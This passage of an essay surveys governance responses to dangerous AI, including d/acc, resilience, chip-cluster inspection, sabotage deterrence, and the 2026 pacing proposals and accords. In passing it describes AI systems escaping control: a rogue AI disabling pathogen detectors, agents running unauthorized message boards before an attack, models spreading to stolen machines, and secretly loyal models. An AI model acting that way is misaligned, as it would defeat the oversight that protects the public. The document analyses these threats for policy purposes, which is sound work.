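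In July 2025 Buterin applied the idea to "AI 2027", a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which a misaligned AI kills everyone with biological weapons by 2030. He objected that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defenses stay much as they are today. In the same scenario, AI cures most diseases before the attack, and he argued that a civilization able to do that could also detect and block a new pathogen. If he is right, people have less reason to help one trusted company or country win the AI race in order to protect everyone else.

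The reply depends on people outside the leading project getting defensive technology that the project does not control. If hospitals bought their pathogen detectors from the company whose AI had gone wrong, the AI could disable the detectors before it attacked.

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose *nonproliferation*, the policy of keeping powerful AI in few hands. They argue that nonproliferation would be hard to enforce because the knowledge needed to build models is widespread and the cost of building them keeps falling. It would also leave the world dependent on a few companies, so one failure could affect everyone. They prefer resilience, which is society's ability to limit the harm from attacks and recover from them.

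Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords. A model asked to write a persuasive email usually can't tell whether the sender is a thief or a shop, because the text may be the same. The email service can detect that one account has written to 50,000 strangers, and the browser can warn that a link leads to a fake bank. They conclude that defenses work better in these places than inside the model. Hugging Face's experience is consistent with this, since refusals hampered its own investigation. But their case for resilience relies partly on their expectation that AI will change society over decades, and no society can recover from an attack that kills nearly everyone.

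Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued against nonproliferation in an April 2025 essay. A new capability first appears in a few expensive models and spreads as cheaper ones catch up. She calls the time in between an *adaptation buffer* and thinks governments should use it to prepare instead of trying to make it last forever. Restricting a capability permanently would require them to control ever smaller amounts of computing power, and so to monitor ever more people.

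Anthropic's early release of Mythos Preview to defenders puts Toner's strategy into practice. Whether a buffer is long enough depends on what society has to do in that time. The US policy on screening DNA orders takes effect over 340 days, while leading open-weight models trail the frontier by about four to eight months, or 120 to 240 days. A government that waited for a dangerous capability to appear at the frontier before starting a similar policy would therefore finish too late, even if it wrote the rules on the first day.

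In a 2023 *Journal of Democracy* article, Bengio proposed something closer to a balance of AI systems. He wanted several governments to fund a network of nonprofit laboratories that would study how to defend people against rogue AI, and build defensive AI systems if necessary. Having several laboratories would let the others respond if one lost control of its AI or someone captured it for their own purposes. The laboratories would share safety research but keep secret anything that could help an attacker.

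The laboratories would need models close to the frontier, which are expensive, and base models different enough that one flaw would not disable all of them. The laboratories' secrecy would also make public oversight harder. But a network with a public mandate could be free of the commercial pressures on today's companies, and someone would be responsible for checking that its members were independent.

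### Watching computers instead of people

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, which only a few companies make. Governments could therefore monitor large computing clusters without monitoring the public. In a method Yonadav Shavit described in 2023, each chip would occasionally save a short fingerprint of the model it was training, and the developer would keep records of the whole training run. Inspectors would pick chips at random and check that the fingerprints matched the records.

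Inspectors would not have to check many chips. If a company secretly used 1,000 of its 100,000 chips for a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time.

As Toner describes, monitoring large chip clusters becomes less effective as the computation needed to train a given model falls. Training a model that needs 10^26 computing operations in 90 days takes about 32,000 chips if each sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in practice. If better algorithms cut the required computation threefold each year, an equally capable model would need about 1,200 chips three years later. If they cut it tenfold each year, it would need 32, which a small business could own. Cluster monitoring therefore works best for the newest models, and only for a while. It also reveals little about models that already exist,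 since a rogue system could run on a small enough number of stolen machines to avoid attention.

Buterin goes beyond inspection in his January 2025 follow-up, "d/acc: one year later". He would first make the users, developers and deployers of AI legally liable for harm. If that was not enough, he would give the world a way to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running. The signatures would work for all chips or none, so the bodies could not switch off only one country's chips. This is a large concession from someone who distrusts central control, although the bodies could only pause AI and would have no say in how it was used.

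### Deterrence by sabotage

In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Meta's Alexandr Wang rely on rivalry between states instead of a common authority. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that tries to dominate through AI. A rival could start with espionage, then secretly corrupt the training run, and finally bomb the data center. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They want states to make the steps of escalation clear in advance and build data centers away from cities.

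Suppose a state values dominance at 100, the present situation at 50, and a bid for dominance that ends in sabotage at 30. It does better to hold back if the chance of sabotage is above about 71 percent. If it fears that a rival will soon pull ahead, it might value the present situation at only 35, and the chance would have to be above about 93 percent. The more a state fears losing the race, the less the threat of sabotage deters it.

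Bombing can destroy a data center but not the algorithms its engineers have already copied elsewhere. Rivals might also mistake an ordinary training run for a bid for dominance, or call it one as an excuse for war. The threat of bombing, like other threats of retaliation, would do little to deter a rogue AI that had already spread.

### The proposals and agreements of 2026

In September 2026 Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement in AI. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a more capable version of the group that attacked Hugging Face could, within 6 to 12 months, take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps:

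1. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts work inside each leading company with roughly an employee's access, as bank supervisors sometimes do, and check how it trains its models.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Governments would have to help, because some of these agreements would be legally difficult.
3. **Coordination with authoritarian governments,** as far as anyone can verify compliance.

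Evaluators embedded in an AI company see far more than they would by testing a finished model. An embedded team at OpenAI might have noticed the agents' unauthorized message boards before the attack on Hugging Face, but only if it had enough staff or trustworthy AI to read the records. Evaluators also depend on the company to act on their reports unless someone else can.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Karpf (2026) objected that the industry should not police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China so that China would not overtake the United States during a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that China's Global Times called this an attempt to preserve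 American "monopolistic hegemony", and that Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins."

On September 29 Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of its board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common testing method and no government-appointed auditor. The companies therefore remain in charge of every layer of oversight. Trump later created a Super Intelligence Force, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

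A few days before the accord, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were still building the channel and intended to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). A warning could let one government shut down a rogue system's machines in its own territory. But the channel does not detect incidents, so it works only if a government knows about one and is willing to admit it.

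In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed laws on November 30 that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit the pace of progress. He reported that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. The limit on pace might require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

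A waiting period slows AI progress most when progress is fastest. Suppose each generation of AI doubles some ability and takes one month to build the next, so that ability grows 4,096-fold in a year. With a 90-day wait, each generation would take four months and ability would grow eightfold. A rival two months behind would trail by a factor of 1.4 instead of 4. If a generation already took eight months, the same wait would reduce a year's growth only from 2.8-fold to 2.1-fold. A waiting period would therefore help keep AI systems evenly matched, provided that every leading developer obeyed it, including for models it never released.

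Amodei still opposes a pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have instead proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate" and that its effort to stay in the lead pushes others to race. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January, but that the White House may resist any bill they pass.

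### Comparing the options

| Option | What someone must observe | Who controls it | What it could stop | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of everyone | People's movements, speech and surroundings | States or a world authority | Attacks that need human hands | Permanent repression |
| Global governance | Dangerous projects in every state | An international body or a dominant state | Wars and reckless state projects | One group captures it and rules everywhere |
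| Defensive technology (d/acc) | Little about individuals | Many makers and users | Attacks that filters or secure software can block | Turning some tools to attack |
| Resilience and adaptation buffers | New capabilities and signs of attack | Many companies and agencies | Misuse after a capability spreads | Favoring some defenders over others |
| Defensive laboratories | Rogue AI and its methods | Several governments | Rogue systems that companies miss | Using secret defensive AI to attack |
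| Cluster monitoring | Large groups of chips | Inspectors, or bodies that can pause chips | Large forbidden training runs | Shutting down rivals |
| Sabotage | Rivals' data centers | Rival states | One state's bid for dominance | An excuse for war |
| Embedded evaluators and pacing | Training and internal use of AI | Companies, and governments if laws pass | Hidden flaws and reckless development at known companies | Leaders shutting out newcomers |

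Filters and patches protect people from strangers but do little against someone who already runs a government or an AI company. Tom Davidson and two co-authors described in 2025 how a small group might use AI to seize power. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him, or a developer could secretly train a model to serve one person while it appeared to serve its customers. Inspectors counting chips would not detect the secret loyalty. Evaluators embedded in the company might find evidence of it in the training data if the company gave them all of that data.

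In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that AI would soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies. He proposed letting courts or a legal panel switch off autonomous weapons that receive unlawful orders, and banning domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. He also wanted anyone facing government action to have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. That access would create a small balance of power by law, but it would work only if the government obeyed the law.

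Dividing control among several bodies can also give each one the power to shut AI down, as Buterin's weekly signatures could. Suppose each of the three bodies has an independent 5 percent chance of being captured by someone who wants to misuse it. If all three must sign, the chance that captured bodies could keep AI running through a necessary pause is about one in 8,000, but the chance that at least one could shut down the world's AI, or threaten to, is about 14 percent. If any two signatures were enough, each chance would be about 0.7 percent.
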